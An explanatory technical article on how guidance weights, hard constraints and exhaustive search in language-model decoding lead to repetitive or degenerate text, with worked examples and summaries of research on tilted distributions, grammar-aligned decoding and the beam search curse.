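# Why strong guidance during decoding makes language models repeat themselves or write nonsense

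## How a decoder picks words and what a guidance weight does

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next. A separate procedure, the decoder, uses those probabilities to choose the words. People who want text with a particular property (cheerful, on a set topic, free of swearing) can retrain the model, or they can leave it as it is and guide the decoder. To guide it, they add a second score that favours words with that property, multiplied by a number called the guidance weight, which sets how much the second score counts. A modest weight tends to work, but a very large one tends to produce repetition or nonsense, even in systems that otherwise have little in common.

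Suppose somebody asks a chatbot about its weekend, and the second score rewards words to do with the sea. With invented replies and invented weights, the effect looks something like this:

| Guidance weight | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | Not much, I stayed in. |
| 2 | I went to the beach and swam until my hands were numb. |
| 6 | Beach, sand, waves, surf, tide, boat, harbour. |
| 12 | sea sea sea sea sea sea sea |

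The second reply is better than the first because it gives the other person something to respond to. The third is no longer a sentence, although every word is on topic. The fourth probably has the highest score per word, because "sea" is the word most closely related to the topic.

### Tokens and log-probabilities

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model looks at the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is then the product of these step-by-step probabilities, a rule that Xie (2017), in *Neural Text Generation*, writes as

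P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

If a model gives "I" a probability of 0.2 as the first token, "went" 0.1 after "I", and "home" 0.5 after "I went", the probability of the whole sequence is their product, 0.01. Over a few hundred tokens the product becomes extremely small, so decoders add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. Here the logarithms are −1.61, −2.30 and −0.69, which add up to about −4.6, the natural logarithm of 0.01.

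A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and adding a token can never raise a text's total log-probability. One unit on the log scale is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Guidance weights usually act on this scale, so a weight that looks small can change the probabilities a lot.

### Greedy decoding, beam search and sampling

The simplest decoder is greedy: at every step it takes the most probable token and moves on. Xie points out that this often misses the most probable sentence, because a sentence can start with a less likely word and make up for it later. Beam search is the usual remedy. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts alive, extends all of them by every possible token, and keeps only the best of the results. With a beam of two and made-up probabilities it goes like this:

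1. The model gives "The" 0.5, "A" 0.4 and "My" 0.1 as opening words. The search keeps "The" and "A" and drops "My".
2. It extends both. "The dog" comes to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, "The man" to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and "A storm" to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. It keeps "A storm" and "The dog".
3. It extends those two. "A storm hit" comes to 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18 and "The dog barked" to 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12. If nothing else does better, these two go through to the next round.

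Greedy decoding, which is beam search with a beam of one, would have chosen "The" at the first step and never reached the storm. Beam search sets aside each text that reaches the end token, and returns the best of these finished texts when it stops. It can't go back to a partial text it has dropped, so it isn't guaranteed to find the mode, the most probable complete output, though a wider beam gives it more chances.

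Sampling does something different. It draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.1 comes up one time in ten. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less adventurous. The model's raw output for each token is a number called a logit, u, and the decoder converts logits to probabilities with

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

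where t is the temperature. Take two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at t = 1. At t = 0.5 they become roughly 0.94 and 0.06, and at t = 2 roughly 0.67 and 0.33. As t approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Many systems also restrict the draw to the k most probable tokens, which goes by the name of top-k sampling.

### The auxiliary score and the weighted-decoding rule

Guidance adds an auxiliary score to all this. The score can be a fact about a word (is it on a list, how long is it), a classifier's opinion of the text, or a learned reward. The language model underneath, whose probabilities the guidance alters, is the base model. In weighted decoding, the plainest version, each candidate word w that might extend a partial text b gets

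score(b, w) = score(b) + log P(w | b) + Σᵢ λᵢ · fᵢ(w)

The first term is the running total for the text so far, and the second is the base model's log-probability for the new word. In the last term, each fᵢ is a feature of the word and each λᵢ is the guidance weight on that feature. When every weight is zero, the rule is ordinary beam search.

In the second step of the search above, "A storm" had a log-probability of −1.02 and "The dog" had −1.61. If a feature equals 1 for animal words and 0 for everything else, giving it a weight of 1 raises "The dog" to −0.61 and puts it ahead, which is the kind of effect people want from guidance. But if the model gives "aardvark" a probability of one in ten thousand after "The", then "The aardvark" starts at −9.9, and a weight of 1 raises it only to −8.9, still far behind. A weight of 9 raises it to −0.9, ahead of "A storm". At that weight, practically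 any animal word beats the best non-animal word, however badly it fits. Large weights break text because the base model's probabilities no longer have much effect on which words are chosen.

Later work usually credits the rule to Hafez, a poetry generator from the University of Southern California that Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017) presented as an interactive demonstration in *Hafez*. It was trained on song lyrics, according to USC Viterbi's *A Rose is a Rose is an Algorithm*. Xie, writing in the same year, describes a similar method for tasks such as translation, in which the weighted log-probability of a second language model is added to the beam-search score. Hafez contributed sliders that let users push a poem towards or away from alliteration, long words, repetition, curse words, topical words, concrete words and positive sentiment. Each slider set one λ. An eighth feature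 had a fixed weight of 5 for words the user asked for and −5 for words the user wanted to exclude. On the log scale, a weight of 5 multiplies a word's probability by about 150.

Ghazvininejad and colleagues also tested which weights people liked. Crowd workers made a poem with the default settings, then at least five more with the sliders moved, and rated them all. In 71% of the 62 completed sessions, the worker rated at least one adjusted poem above the default. The team then fitted a quadratic curve to the change in rating against the change in each weight, and reset each default to the peak of its curve. When 29 users compared the old and new defaults, they preferred the new one 59% of the time. That is a modest gain on little data. A curve with one peak also seems wrong for sentiment, because users preferred both gloomier and more cheerful poems to the neutral default. Still, the team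 assumed that more of a feature is not always better.

The same rule can be used with sampling, though the scale of the weight changes somewhat. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) reports a version for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released that year. This version replaces beam search with top-5 sampling, on the grounds that beam search degrades GPT-2's text. It also adds ten times a word's own probability to every word on a topic list, which makes listed words eleven times as likely before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. That corresponds to a λ of only 2.4 in the formula above, so a weight of 10 can change word probabilities by very different amounts in different systems.

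### Soft guidance and hard constraints

A guidance weight makes a word more or less likely, but doesn't guarantee that it will or won't appear. *Neural Language Generation* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2020) distinguishes such soft constraints from hard ones, which rule out any output that violates them. The poetry generator Hafez uses both. Before writing a line, it builds a finite-state acceptor that encodes every word sequence that keeps the metre and ends the lines with the rhyme words, and the decoder considers only words the acceptor allows. Its list of unwanted words is a soft constraint, even though it is meant to keep those words out. A weight of −5 makes such a word about 150 times less likely, but the word can still appear if the base model gives it a high enough probability.

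An extreme enough weight turns a preference into a strict rule. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) notes that a weight of minus infinity on repeated word sequences is equivalent to n-gram blocking, a common rule that forbids any sequence of n words from occurring twice. OpenAI lets developers add a "logit bias" of between −100 and 100 to any token before sampling. A bias of 1 or −1 makes the token slightly more or less likely, while the extremes amount to exclusive selection or a ban, though on its help page OpenAI claims only that −100 blocks the token "in most cases".

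Banning one token is the less dangerous of the two extremes, because it leaves all the others in the order that the base model gave them, and the model can usually find another way to express the idea. If the decoder has to select the same token at every step, it can only repeat that token.

### Four kinds of broken text

Degenerate output is text that is repetitive, ungrammatical, meaningless or empty, whatever its score. It takes four main forms under strong guidance, and See and colleagues' chatbot produced all four at extreme weights.

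In a repetition loop, a model keeps repeating a word or phrase and the text never moves on. This can happen without guidance. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, show GPT-2 with plain beam search repeating the name of a Mexican university. Guidance can also cause a loop. Tsai, Oraby and colleagues (2021), in *Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation*, steered a model that writes restaurant recommendations towards a positive tone. Their method shifts the model's internal states, then mixes the resulting word probabilities with the original ones. When the shifted probabilities had a share of 0.1, the model wrote an ordinary sentence about a nice restaurant. At 0.5, some settings produced trailing fragments. At 0.9, the model repeated a placeholder for a detail that was not in the input, with "there is" between the repetitions.

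A keyword list, like the third reply in the opening example, has the right vocabulary but no grammar. A score for unusual vocabulary tends to produce rare-word nonsense, which strings together unusual words or bits of several languages. The fourth form is an empty or one-word reply, which has almost no words to find fault with.

### How researchers measure it, and what slips through

The obvious way to measure loops is to count repeated n-grams (runs of n tokens). Holtzman and colleagues call a text stuck if it ends with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated at least three times in a row. This test detects "sea sea sea" but misses the keyword list, the rare-word nonsense and the one-word reply. Text length also distorts the count. Texts from wider beams looked less repetitive, largely because they were shorter.

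Distinct n-gram counts measure variety, usually as the number of different n-grams divided by the total. The seven-word "sea" reply contains six two-word sequences, all identical, so it scores one sixth. The seven-word keyword list scores 1, the maximum, as would most rare-word nonsense. A one-word reply has no two-word sequences to count. Length distorts this measure too. In Holtzman and colleagues' beam-search texts, the number of distinct three-token sequences stayed flat and very low as the beam widened, while the texts got shorter, so the ratio would have risen with no gain in variety.

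Perplexity is the standard stand-in for fluency. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

"I went home" has a total of −4.6 over three tokens, which gives a perplexity of about 4.6, as if the model had been choosing between four or five equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable. Researchers have often taken it to mean the text is better, which is badly wrong for loops. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) took 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles and appended the last ten tokens of each twelve more times. Average perplexity fell from 412 to under 5. A few extreme passages inflate the first figure, and the longer texts would have scored somewhat lower anyway, but perplexity did not rise for any passage.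 Wang and colleagues also found that good short sentences often score in the hundreds, so perplexity is a poor guide to the quality of brief replies.

Guidance can also raise perplexity. *Look It Up* (2026), a paper on watermarking (hiding a statistical signature in generated text), reports a median perplexity of 9.58 with a logit bias that moves the model off its most probable tokens, and 4.22 without it. Because loops lower perplexity and unlikely words raise it, a batch containing both can have an average that looks normal. Holtzman and colleagues therefore treat the perplexity of human text as the target. Under GPT-2 that was 12.38, compared with 1.48 for beam search and 22.73 for unrestricted sampling. Matching the target does not show that a text is good. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) finds that perplexity and coherence do not agree on steered text, and treats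 the perplexity results as not particularly meaningful.

Human raters notice all four kinds of breakage, and their judgments can overrule automatic scores. In Tsai and colleagues' tests of negative and positive styles, weighted decoding scored lower than a specially trained model on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts, but people rated its output as more fluent. The samples were small, at 40 per style with three ratings each. Raters who see one text at a time also can't tell whether the system gives everyone the same answer. Model judges (classifiers or language models that grade text) are practical to run on thousands of outputs, but they can make the same mistakes as the guide. Tsai and colleagues measured sentiment and formality with the same classifiers that had steered the decoding, so any text those classifiers wrongly scored as matching the target style would have counted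 as a success.

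## Why a large weight pulls text away from ordinary language

Weighted decoding adds its bonus one word at a time, so it is hard to tell how a given weight affects a whole reply. The effect is easier to see if we imagine listing every complete text a model might write and changing all their probabilities at once.

### The tilted distribution

Write p₀(y) for the base model's probability of a complete text y, and r(y) for that text's auxiliary score. Guidance replaces p₀ with a new distribution q. A good q has a high average score but stays close to p₀, because the grammar and the good sense come from p₀. The standard measure of closeness is the KL divergence,

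KL(q ‖ p₀) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p₀(y) )

which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The guidance weight λ sets how much divergence a gain in score is worth, so the quantity to maximise is

λ · (average of r under q) − KL(q ‖ p₀)

Exactly one distribution does best:

pλ(y) = p₀(y) · exp(λ · r(y)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of p₀(y) · exp(λ · r(y)) over all texts y. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and the result is the tilted distribution.

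*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. Moving λ · r(y) inside the logarithm turns the objective into

Σ q(y) · log( p₀(y) · exp(λ · r(y)) / q(y) ) = log Z − KL(q ‖ pλ)

Log Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when KL(q ‖ pλ) is zero, which happens only when q is pλ. The formula is much older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through statistical physics, control theory and reinforcement learning, and says that people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. They usually write it with β = 1/λ, so a large β means weak guidance.

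Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, work through a case with two possible answers to a political question. The base model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%, and the user scores them 1 and 2 respectively. At a weight of 1, the tilt multiplies the odds of the neutral answer by e, about 2.7, raising its probability to 23%. By the same formula, a weight of 3 would raise it to 69% and a weight of 10 to 99.96%. The output stays readable at any weight in this example because both answers are decent prose.

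If r is a sum of word features, the logarithm of p₀(y) · exp(λ · r(y)) is the text's log-probability plus λ times its total feature score. Weighted decoding adds up the same total, so beam search with word bonuses searches for the mode of the tilted distribution, and sampling with word bonuses approximately draws from it.

### From zero weight to infinite weight

At a weight of zero, exp(λ · r(y)) equals 1 for every text, so the tilted distribution is the same as the base model's. As the weight grows, the probability of any text scoring even slightly below the maximum shrinks exponentially relative to that of the top-scoring texts, and in the limit only the top-scoring texts keep any probability. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the same limit in training, where a model that maximises reward with no KL term collapses into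 a degenerate distribution. *SuperHF* (2023) describes the result as a model that puts all its probability on one optimal sequence.

If several texts tie for the top score, they keep the relative probabilities that the base model gave them. As the weight grows, the divergence from the base model approaches −log of their combined base probability. This is 2.3 if the top scorers make up a tenth of everything the base model writes, and 13.8 if they make up one part in a million. The divergence therefore depends heavily on whether ordinary sentences are among the top scorers, and they aren't when the score counts words about the sea.

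The base model's own log-probability can also serve as the auxiliary score. The tilted distribution is then proportional to p₀(y) raised to the power 1 + λ, which is the same as lowering the temperature over whole texts to 1/(1 + λ). The usual temperature setting is similar but not identical, because it acts on one token at a time. As λ grows to infinity, the distribution concentrates on the mode, the most probable text. Holtzman and colleagues found that decoding for high probability gives badly degenerate text, so pushing hard towards a maximum can ruin the output even when the score and the base model agree completely.

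Under an exact tilt, the average score can't fall as the weight rises. Dymetman shows that log Z is a convex function of the weight and that its slope is the average score, and the slope of a convex function never decreases. If the auxiliary score drops at high weights in an experiment, either the decoder did not follow the tilt or the researchers measured something other than the score they steered with.

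### A single step with invented numbers

Suppose a chatbot has written "I like coffee" and a feature rewards words related to coffee. It has three candidates for the next step. Ending the reply has a log-probability of −0.5 and a feature value of 0, "drinks" has −2 and 0.3, and "latte" has −6 and 0.9. All these numbers are invented. Adding the weighted feature to the log-probability gives:

| Guidance weight | end | "drinks" | "latte" | Highest |
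|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −6.0 | end |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −2.4 | end |
| 6 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 | "drinks" |
| 8 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | "latte" |
| 11 | −0.5 | 1.3 | 3.9 | "latte" |

Ending the reply scores highest at weights below 5, "drinks" scores highest from 5 to about 6.7, and "latte" scores highest above that. "I like coffee drinks" is a passable sentence, but "I like coffee latte" is not. The base model gives "latte" about 1/245 the probability of stopping, but its feature value is three times that of "drinks", so a large enough weight always puts "latte" first.

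The positive numbers in the table cause separate trouble. Without guidance, a text's total log-probability can only fall as the text gets longer. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built an exact search for machine translation on this fact. Once a partial translation's total drops below that of a finished one, the search can safely throw it away, since no continuation will bring the total back up. They note that a reward for each word breaks the rule. (Translation systems sometimes include such a reward on purpose, to counter a bias towards short output.)

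At a weight of 11, each "latte" adds 3.9 to the total. Stopping at once scores −0.5, stopping after ten lattes scores 38.5, and stopping after twenty scores 77.5. If the numbers stay the same from step to step, another "latte" always raises the score, so the search never reaches a best text. The tilted distribution no longer exists either, because each extra "latte" multiplies a text's contribution to Z by about 49 and the sum over all lengths is infinite. Dymetman states that Z must be finite, which is guaranteed when the set of texts is finite or the score has an upper limit. Neither condition holds when every word earns a bonus and length has no cap. Real systems cap the length, and the best-scoring text then runs to the cap.

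Sampling works somewhat better because it rescales the candidates' probabilities to sum to one at each step, so positive scores don't add up to favor longer replies. Counting only the three candidates here, the chance of stopping at each step is 81% at a weight of zero, 31% at 6 and 1% at 11. A sampled reply at weight 11 would still end, but it would take about 88 steps on average, and most of those steps would produce "latte".

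### What word-by-word scores leave out

Most features in weighted decoding score each word without regard to the text before it. Tsai and colleagues define the method as multiplying the base model's probability for a word by a classifier's estimate for that word, so "latte" gets the same score of 0.9 after "I ordered a" as it does after "latte latte latte". All the information about grammar is in the base model's log-probability, and a feature with a large weight overwhelms it. Words are then ranked by topic, which accounts for the keyword lists. A classifier that takes the whole text as input could in principle give a list of nouns a lower score, though learned scores have other faults.

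Scoring one step at a time also ignores what a choice makes possible later. To sample from the tilted distribution word by word, a decoder would need

probability of w ∝ P(w | text so far) · exp(λ · f(w)) · h(text so far, w)

where h is the average of exp(λ × all later bonuses) over the ways the base model might continue after w. Weighted decoding leaves out h. In a simple enough model the term is computable. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) treats models in which each token depends only on the one before, and there h comes from a backward recursion that starts at the last position and multiplies by the same matrix at each earlier one. A large language model conditions each token on everything before it, so there is no such shortcut, and the number of possible continuations is far too large to sum over.

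The coffee example shows how the omission can trap a greedy decoder in a repetition loop. At a weight of 6, "drinks" scores −0.2 and stopping scores −0.5, so the decoder chooses "drinks". If the scores stay the same at each step, it keeps choosing "drinks" and never stops. But each "drinks" lowers the total score, so the best complete text under the same objective is the one that stops immediately.

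The example is least realistic in keeping its numbers fixed, because in a real model every odd word changes the context for the next one. Phrases like "I like coffee latte" are rare in training data, so the model's probabilities for the words that follow are probably less reliable and less likely to return the reply to normal English. In a loop, the repeated word can even become more likely each time it appears. Even if one odd word didn't make another more likely, a 2% chance of an odd word at each step would put at least one in 64% of fifty-word replies. This part of the explanation is less certain than the algebra, because it depends on how a particular model behaves on strange input.

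### Hard constraints and masking

A hard constraint is an infinite weight on a yes-or-no score. If valid texts score 1 and all others score 0, then as the weight goes to infinity, the tilted distribution becomes the base model conditioned on validity, which rules out invalid texts and keeps the relative probabilities of valid ones. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the KL penalty as setting the strength of a Bayesian update, so removing the penalty amounts to treating the observation as absolute truth. An infinite weight therefore doesn't have to make the text worse, provided that many good texts share the top score and the decoder actually conditions on it.

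Decoders usually enforce a rule by masking, which removes every token that would break the rule at the current step and rescales the rest. Conditioning on the rule would also weight each token by its chance of leading to a valid ending. Suppose token A has probability 0.9 but leads to a valid ending only 1% of the time, while token B has probability 0.1 and always leads to one. If both tokens are legal at this step, masking picks A 90% of the time. Conditioning picks A only about 8% of the time, because its weight is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 against 0.1 for B. Once masking has picked A, it has to force the text into the rare ending that the rule permits, however unnatural that ending is. A token that is nearly always legal can cause a different problem, such as endless whitespace in JSON output.

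Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, show the distortion in a small experiment. They asked Mixtral, an open-weight language model, for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced around 90% of the time without constraints. They then imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and every five-digit string starting with 1. The model gives 0 and 1 roughly equal chances as the first digit, and the mask permits both. Once the model has started with 0, the mask forces it to write 00000, which doesn't end in 1. Under masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1.

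### Correcting the mask

Park and colleagues use the term grammar-aligned decoding for sampling valid texts in proportion to the base model's probabilities. The exact rule multiplies each token's probability by its expected future grammaticality, which is the chance that the unguided base model would go on to finish a valid text. This chance is h for a yes-or-no score. Masking in effect replaces it with 1 whenever it is above zero.

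Their algorithm, ASAp, learns the missing factor from its own samples:

1. It starts as plain masking, with the factor set to 1 for every legal token.
2. After each sample, it records how much probability the mask removed at each step.
3. It works back from the end of the sample and lowers the factor for every prefix along the way.
4. It draws the next sample with the corrected factors.

With enough samples, the factors converge to the right values, but in practice this can take a very long time. The team ran ASAp and plain masking for 2,000 samples each on 36 problems with Mistral-7B, another open-weight model. ASAp came closer than masking to the model's own averages on two of the three kinds of problem and did slightly worse on the third, which had only six problems. On one problem, ASAp returned a correct solution 1,588 times, compared with 12 for masking. On another, where ASAp converged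 slowly, it was correct 69 times, compared with 363 for masking.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp is slow because it can't discount an error until it has encountered it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the text. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) limited ASAp to 100 samples per grammar because of the computation it required, and found it further from the target than plain masking on 11 of 14 grammars. On a full grammar for database queries, it took about 84 minutes to produce one sample. Their alternative, SHIM, trains a small model once per grammar to use the parser's state to estimate the chance of a valid ending. SHIM's divergence from the target was four to five times lower than masking's on average, at nearly the same speed, although masking did best on one of four database queries.

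*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes another method. It gives the example of a rule that no word may exceed five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule at any step, but then no legal token continues the text sensibly, and the total probability of the legal tokens is very low. The method keeps several partial texts at once and multiplies each one's importance by this total at every step. From time to time, it drops texts with low importance and copies those with high importance. In the example with A and B, texts that began with A would lose 99% of their importance as soon as the model reached the bottleneck, which restores the 8%, at least on average.

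Checking all 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary against a rule at every step is slow, so the method draws tokens until one passes, without redrawing any it has rejected. It estimates the sum from the number of rejected tokens and their total probability. Lipkin and colleagues tested it with five partial texts on versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The middle column below comes from a faster sampler that draws from the same distribution as masking.

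| Task | No constraint | Masking | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.608 |
| JSON documents | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.903 |
| Goals in a planning language | 0.032 | 0.180 | 0.528 |
| Drug-like molecules | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.568 |
| Pattern matching | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.990 |

The figures are accuracies, except for molecules, which are scored on drug-likeness. Masking beat the unconstrained model on every task, so the benefit of the rule outweighed the distortion from masking. The correction helped most with planning goals and did not help with molecules or patterns, where the checker allows a partial text only if some valid ending exists. The corrected method took roughly 2.6 to 5 times as long as the uncorrected one. For database queries, drawing ten complete texts and discarding the invalid ones did almost as well (0.600) in about half the time.

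### Where the breaking point lies

The threshold weight at which a worse-fitting candidate overtakes a better-fitting one is the gap in log-probability divided by the gap in feature value. That gave 1.5 / 0.3 = 5 for "drinks" over stopping, and 4 / 0.6 ≈ 6.7 for "latte" over "drinks". The formula is exact, but the threshold changes at every step of a reply and depends on the words the decoder chose earlier. After "I went to the", dozens of nouns fit about equally well, so a small weight can pick a topical one without harm. After "the United States of", almost nothing fits except "America", so only a large weight can insert another word.

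The weight's units are also arbitrary. Multiplying a feature by ten makes the same text break down at a tenth of the weight. The effect of a given weight also depends on the decoder. With the same invented numbers, greedy decoding stopped ending its replies at a weight of 5 and an unrestricted search did so at about 6.7, while sampling got worse gradually, with no threshold.

Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that if scores lie between 0 and B, the KL divergence of an exact tilt from the base model is at most of the order of λB. This limit is useful for keeping guidance mild, but divergence is a poor measure of damage to the text. A model that switches from prose to competent verse diverges a lot and still writes well. One stray word can spoil a sentence, yet it may add only a few units of divergence. For their claim that a large weight leads to over-steering and degenerate output, they cite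 earlier experiments and don't derive it from the formula.

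## Search experiments in which more probable text reads worse

A decoder can optimize hard without any auxiliary score, by searching more thoroughly for the text that the base model rates most probable. Machine translation researchers tried this for years and got worse translations. Beam search may have been making mistakes, or the most probable translation may often be a bad one. If the second explanation is right, the auxiliary score can't be the only cause of failure under strong guidance. Most of the experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and used models that are small by current standards.

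### The beam search curse

A wider beam generally finds more probable translations, but translation quality falls once the beam grows past a fairly small width. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) lists beam search among the field's six main problems for this reason, and later papers call the effect the beam search curse. *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models* (Cohen and Beck, 2019) reports the same decline outside translation. The columns below give the beam width, and a higher score means more overlap with human-written references.

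| Task | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 25.27 | 26.00 | 26.11 | 25.11 | 23.09 | 21.38 |
| English–French translation | 40.15 | 40.77 | 40.83 | 40.52 | 38.64 | 35.03 |
| Summarisation | 33.56 | 34.22 | 34.16 | 34.01 | 33.67 | 33.23 |
| Image captions | 29.66 | 32.36 | 31.96 | 30.04 | 29.87 | 29.79 |

Every task scores best at a beam width of 3 or 5. By width 250, the score has fallen almost six points for French translation and one point for summarisation.

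### Finding the true mode

Even a beam of 250 discards nearly everything, so these scores don't settle whether the search or its objective is at fault. To settle it, Stahlberg and Byrne found the actual mode for each of 2,169 English–German news sentences. Their search works like this:

1. Run beam search and record the log-probability of its best translation as the score to beat.
2. Build translations one token at a time, following each as deep as it will go before trying alternatives. Always try the end token first.
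3. Abandon a partial translation when its total falls below the score to beat.
4. When a finished translation does better, make its total the new score to beat. When there is nothing left to try, the current best is the mode.

The length ratio in the results is the length of the output divided by the length of the reference translation.

| Search | BLEU | Length ratio | Missed the mode | Empty output |
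|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half the sentences, the most probable translation (the mode) was empty, containing only the end token. Almost all source sentences longer than 40 tokens had an empty mode. Beam search gave decent translations because it usually failed to find the mode, and these search errors hid the fact that finding the most probable translation was the wrong objective. Even a beam of 100 missed the mode 53.6% of the time. The mode was also empty for 47.7% of sentences with a recurrent network and 41.2% with a convolutional one. A larger and better Transformer reduced the rate to 25.8%.

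### Length bias

Every extra token lowers a text's total log-probability, so an empty translation has an advantage over a twenty-word sentence. Researchers call the resulting tendency towards short output "length bias".

Stahlberg and Byrne tested how much of the failure output length explains. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable translations were only slightly longer than that minimum, so the problem wasn't confined to empty output. They then fixed the length exactly, on the 48.3% of sentences where they could compare the methods. Exact search scored 37.0 BLEU, the same as beam search, when its output had to match the length of the beam-search output. It scored 37.9 when its output had to match the length of the human reference, which a real system wouldn't know.

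The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides the total log-probability by the number of tokens. On the same sentences, it raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU. Stahlberg and Byrne stress that this is still below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search, and conclude that normalisation leaves the underlying modelling problem in place. They may be right, but normalisation recovered 9.2 of the 9.8 points lost, so length accounted for most of the loss on these sentences.

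### The mode is a rare event

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that researchers were wrong to judge a model by its mode, the single most probable output, which is what MAP decoding searches for. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of a hundred tosses is a hundred heads. But that sequence would almost never occur, and it would be a very misleading summary of how the coin behaves.

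Researchers trained translation models between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 samples per sentence. The samples matched human translations fairly well in length and word choice, while beam-search output deviated on both. On news text and other test material, the 1,000 samples covered only 6.9% to 9.1% of the total probability for German, and under 1% for the other two languages. The empty translation appeared among the samples for 2.8% to 33.3% of test sentences, depending on the language pair, and when it did, it usually appeared only once. The most probable text can therefore have a probability of only about one in a thousand.

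This means the model doesn't give most of its probability to empty translations, but sampling from it still isn't a good way to translate. On METEOR, another measure of overlap with references, single samples averaged 22.4 on the test material and beam search averaged 28.6. Eikema and Aziz got better results from minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of samples and returns the one most similar, on average, to the others. The method doesn't choose an empty translation because it resembles none of the others. With 30 samples, the method averaged 28.8, scoring higher than beam search on Nepali and Sinhala overall but lower on German.

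Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, found that minimum Bayes risk decoding avoids the beam search curse, since its translations kept improving as they raised the number of samples from 5 to 100. But the translations took on the faults of whatever similarity measure they used, including its length bias. German–French reference translations averaged 20.2 tokens, while the method's translations averaged 18.0 tokens with a measure that penalizes extra material and 20.9 with one that penalizes omissions.

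### Improbable openings

A hundred heads is only unusual, so the coin example doesn't explain why a highly probable translation can be empty and therefore useless. Cohen and Beck give a more specific account, in which the bad high-probability texts start with a very unlikely token and continue with very likely ones.

A copy of the source sentence, for example, can be more probable than a proper translation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the first word of a copy a probability of only 0.001, but gives each of the next nineteen words 0.95 once it has copied the first. The copy's total probability is about 0.00038, roughly ten times the 0.000037 of a proper twenty-word translation at 0.6 per word. A narrow beam drops the copy at the first step because its first word is so improbable. A beam of 250 may well keep it until its total probability overtakes the translation's. An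 empty translation is the extreme case, because its improbable first token ends the sentence and no later tokens lower its probability.

Cohen and Beck define the discrepancy gap as the log-probability of the best available token minus that of the token chosen. In their example, the candidates after the French word "comment" are "vas" (−0.69), "est" (−0.92) and "venu" (−2.99), so the gaps are 0, 0.23 and 2.30. In English–German translation, 386 of the outputs from a beam of width 5 opened with something other than the most probable token. Of these, 200 scored better than the greedy translation and 169 scored worse. Wider beams chose more tokens with large gaps early in the output, and these choices mostly occurred in worse translations. Cohen and Beck then barred the search from choosing any token with too large a gap, or too low a rank among the candidates. Either limit removed the degradation,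 which is stronger evidence than the correlation alone that these choices cause it.

Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, reach a similar place from psycholinguistics. They start from the hypothesis that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. The information in a word is its surprisal, −log P, and an early end token packs a great deal of surprisal into one step. Their first penalty on uneven text is

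penalty = Σ (surprisal of the chosen token − surprisal of the most probable token)²

Each bracketed term in the penalty is the gap that Cohen and Beck measure, so the two explanations are more similar than they appear. Meister and colleagues prove that with an infinite weight on this penalty, the highest-scoring text is the one greedy search finds. They argue that a small beam applies a looser version of the same rule. In their English–French tests, ordinary beam search fell from 36.42 BLEU at width 5 to 14.66 at width 500, but with penalties of this kind it stayed at about 36. Even an infinite weight on the penalty gives readable translations, which is unusual for an auxiliary score. The penalty rewards agreement with the base model at every step, whereas a topic bonus rewards departures from it.

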